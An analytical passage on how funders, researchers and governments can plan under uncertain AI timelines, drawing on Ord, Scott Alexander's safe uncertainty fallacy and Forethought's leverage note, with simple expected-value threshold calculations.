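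Ord's own forecast is for AI that could take over the world if its goals conflicted with ours, and that doubles the rate of scientific and technological progress. His median is 2038, and his 80% range is 3 to 100 years. His figures for both forecasts predate the AI Futures Project's November update, in which all the authors expected a superhuman AI researcher in 2027. Someone who, like Ord, defers partly to experts should now have an earlier median than he did in March, but not necessarily a narrow range.

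Ord warns against three ways of handling this uncertainty. Some people choose whichever credible date suits them, like a mayor who hears that the local volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year and acts as if it won't. Others wait for certainty, which is unlikely to come before the events do, and by then only the bluntest responses will be left. Others plan around a single number, but Ord points out that most people who hear "four years" will take it to mean between three and five.

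Ord recommends hedging by putting somewhat more effort into early dates than their probability alone would justify, because the world is least prepared for an early arrival. He thinks governments and academics do too little of this, but that people who already work on AI risk may do too much and neglect projects that need five years or more. By 2035 there could be different leading companies, a different government in Washington and a much stronger Chinese chip industry, so plans tailored to today's conditions would lose much of their value.

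The split programme is close to what Ord suggests, and his reasons support it without relying on any estimate of the brain's computing power. His argument is less helpful for deciding how to divide the money, because many different distributions count as "broad". For example, Kokotajlo's March forecast and Ord's are both broad, but their medians are eight years apart.

### The safe uncertainty fallacy

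Ord's mayor makes a mistake that Scott Alexander had already named. In *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*, on Astral Codex Ten, Alexander describes people who assume a situation is completely uncertain and conclude, "Therefore, it'll be fine." He was criticizing the economist Tyler Cowen, who had argued that nobody can predict the long-term effects of a radical technology, just as nobody could predict those of printing or fossil fuels. Cowen considered human extinction one distant possibility among many and thought society should go ahead with AI.

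Alexander asks readers to imagine that astronomers have spotted an alien starship 100 miles long approaching Earth. Nobody would have any idea what was about to happen, and that wouldn't be reassuring. We couldn't estimate the chance that the aliens would kill everyone by listing a hundred possible outcomes, such as aliens who want to trade or to study us, and giving each a 1% chance. The answer would depend on how finely we divided the list, as it did when the middle case became three. Past frequencies don't settle the question either. No major invention has wiped out humanity, but by Alexander's count, more intelligent human species have replaced their predecessors about a dozen times.

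In the funder's example, someone who waits because nobody knows the compute requirement is acting as if the high case had a probability of more than two-thirds. Their decision therefore depends on a strong opinion about the brain, which contradicts their claim that nobody knows the requirement.

A more defensible version of Cowen's position is that if we can't foresee the effects of AI, we may not be able to foresee the effects of trying to make it safer, and some of those efforts could backfire. That is a reason to choose measures that do little harm if they turn out to be unnecessary, but not a reason to expect that everything will go well.

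Alexander says to assign a probability of 50% to a claim we know nothing about. This rule can't work for several claims about brain compute at once, but his criticism of the fallacy doesn't depend on it.

Some of Cotra's critics committed the fallacy too, as Alexander noted in his Astral Codex Ten retrospective. But uncertainty isn't a reason to expect early dates either, so a funder who plans only for the low case because "it could happen any day" makes the opposite mistake.

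### The view that timelines rarely matter

Some campaigners for a pause in AI development think people spend far too much time on timelines. They argue that a good measure should work whether AI arrives in three years or fifteen, and that a plan that changes with every new forecast was too fragile to begin with. They have seen people abandon a project that would have peaked in 2029 and spend months looking for a faster one. The replacement was often worse and achieved no more by the same date.

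This is right whenever one option is close to the best in every plausible case. If the split programme had a payoff of 10 instead of 7 in the middle case, it would equal or beat the central plan in all three cases, and the funder would need a brain estimate only to decide whether to wait. Waiting would be better only if the high case were more than 78% likely.

However, that condition is often hard to meet. A single campaign may suit every date, but a funder with a large budget still has to divide it between a two-year research project and a ten-year training programme. Forecasts can also persuade people who would otherwise give AI no priority, including people in government. The campaigners' point applies better to small changes in a forecast. At recent growth rates, raising the estimate from 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁶ FLOP/s moves the date by less than two years, and few plans are timed so precisely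 that this should change them.

### A grant-maker

Grant-makers have to consider both how likely AI is to arrive at a particular time and how much good their money can do if it does. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) calls the second of these "leverage" and compares three dates for the full automation of AI research: 2027, 2035 and 2045. It is a rough research note, and its numbers are guesses.

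People usually argue for concentrating on 2027 because the risk of AI taking over is higher if it arrives early, and fewer people are prepared. Forethought replies that, provided humanity keeps control, the future would be worth perhaps 30–50% more after an arrival in 2035 than in 2027, partly because a small group would be less likely to seize power. If so, reducing the risk of takeover by one percentage point in the 2035 scenario would do as much good as reducing it by up to one and a half points in the 2027 scenario. Experienced researchers who can start at once may well achieve that larger reduction for 2027, but funders probably can't, because it is hard to spend tens of billions of dollars usefully in two years. The note therefore suggests that funders have more leverage if AI arrives towards the later end of a range of two to ten years.

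That conclusion depends on political guesses, such as how much worse the future would be if China led in AI. It is also only about leverage, so a funder who now considers 2027 much more likely than 2035 could still put most of the money toward 2027.

Some grants suit only one of the dates. Outreach to school pupils and support for junior politicians take years to have an effect, while detailed plans for using today's safety techniques are most valuable if AI comes soon. The brain estimate has little influence on this choice because, at recent growth rates, it would have to change by more than four orders of magnitude to move the forecast from 2027 to 2035. A grant-maker who suspends judgement about the brain and one who uses 10¹⁵ FLOP/s should therefore fund much the same things, unless the second funds only what suits the central date. The exceptions are grants whose value depends directly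 on FLOP/s, such as hardware for brain emulation.

### A researcher choosing a project

Unlike a grant-maker, one person usually can't divide their effort among many dates. In *What timelines to act on*, Delaney agrees with Ord about broad timelines but suggests planning, as a shortcut, for a date with about a 30% chance of AI arriving before it. For the bell curve centred on 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, that 30% chance corresponds to a brain estimate of about 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, which would bring a forecast forward by just under two years. Delaney also suggests that people specialise, with those in AI companies and key government jobs concentrating on very short timelines and school pupils on longer ones.

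Ord's example of writing a book shows how a researcher might choose. He estimates that a book needs about five years to have a real effect, including the time to plan, write and publish it and for people to read it. He gave a 20% chance of transformative AI within five years, so the book keeps 80% of the value it would otherwise have. If a quicker project would certainly finish in time, the book is still the better choice if it would do more than 1.25 times as much good, assuming AI didn't arrive first. If the chance of AI arriving too soon were 50%, the book would have to do more than twice as much good.

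A brain estimate could change that decision, but only in a narrow range of cases. Suppose a researcher with Ord's forecast learned that the brain figure was 100 times lower than expected, and made every date in the forecast three and a half years earlier. The chance of AI arriving within five years would rise from 20% to roughly 35%, based on a straight line between Ord's five-year figure and his median. The book would then have to do about 1.5 times as much good as the alternative, up from 1.25. The discovery would change the decision only if the researcher's own estimate of that ratio fell between those two numbers, and people can rarely judge the value of their projects that precisely.

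Ord guesses that if a five-to-ten-year project looked best before anyone considered AI timelines, it would still be best about half the time after they were considered. He adds that AI safety work may do more good now than later, when more people will be doing it, and that this advantage sometimes outweighs the risk of finishing too late.

### A government deciding when to prepare

Governments have longer lead times than researchers and more to lose. *AI National Security Scenarios*, the report of a workshop at the Canadian think tank CIGI, concludes that governments must prepare for a full range of possibilities, explicitly including AGI or superintelligence within five years.

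Whether to begin now depends on a simple comparison. Each year of delay saves one year's cost of preparation, but it also leaves the country unprepared for a year longer. Delay is worse if:

chance of AI arriving in that year × cost of being unprepared > cost of preparing for a year

Ord's forecast of 20% over five years is about 4.4% a year. On that forecast, a government should start preparing if the loss from being unprepared would be more than about 23 times the cost of a year of preparation. Cotra's 2020 forecast gave about an 8% chance by 2030, or 0.8% a year, which raises the threshold to about 120 times. The two forecasts therefore lead to different decisions only if the government's estimate of the ratio falls between about 23 and 120. A government that estimates it at 200 should prepare on either forecast, and one that estimates it at 10 should wait.

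For a disaster as large as many AI researchers worry about, the ratio is probably far above 120, at least for cheap measures such as training officials, testing AI models and planning for emergencies. A government can take those steps without an estimate of the brain's computing power. The forecast is more likely to matter for expensive or disruptive measures, such as rebuilding critical computer systems or limiting the size of training runs. A government could prepare for these now and set a trigger for carrying them out, early enough to allow for the years it takes to pass laws and hire staff.
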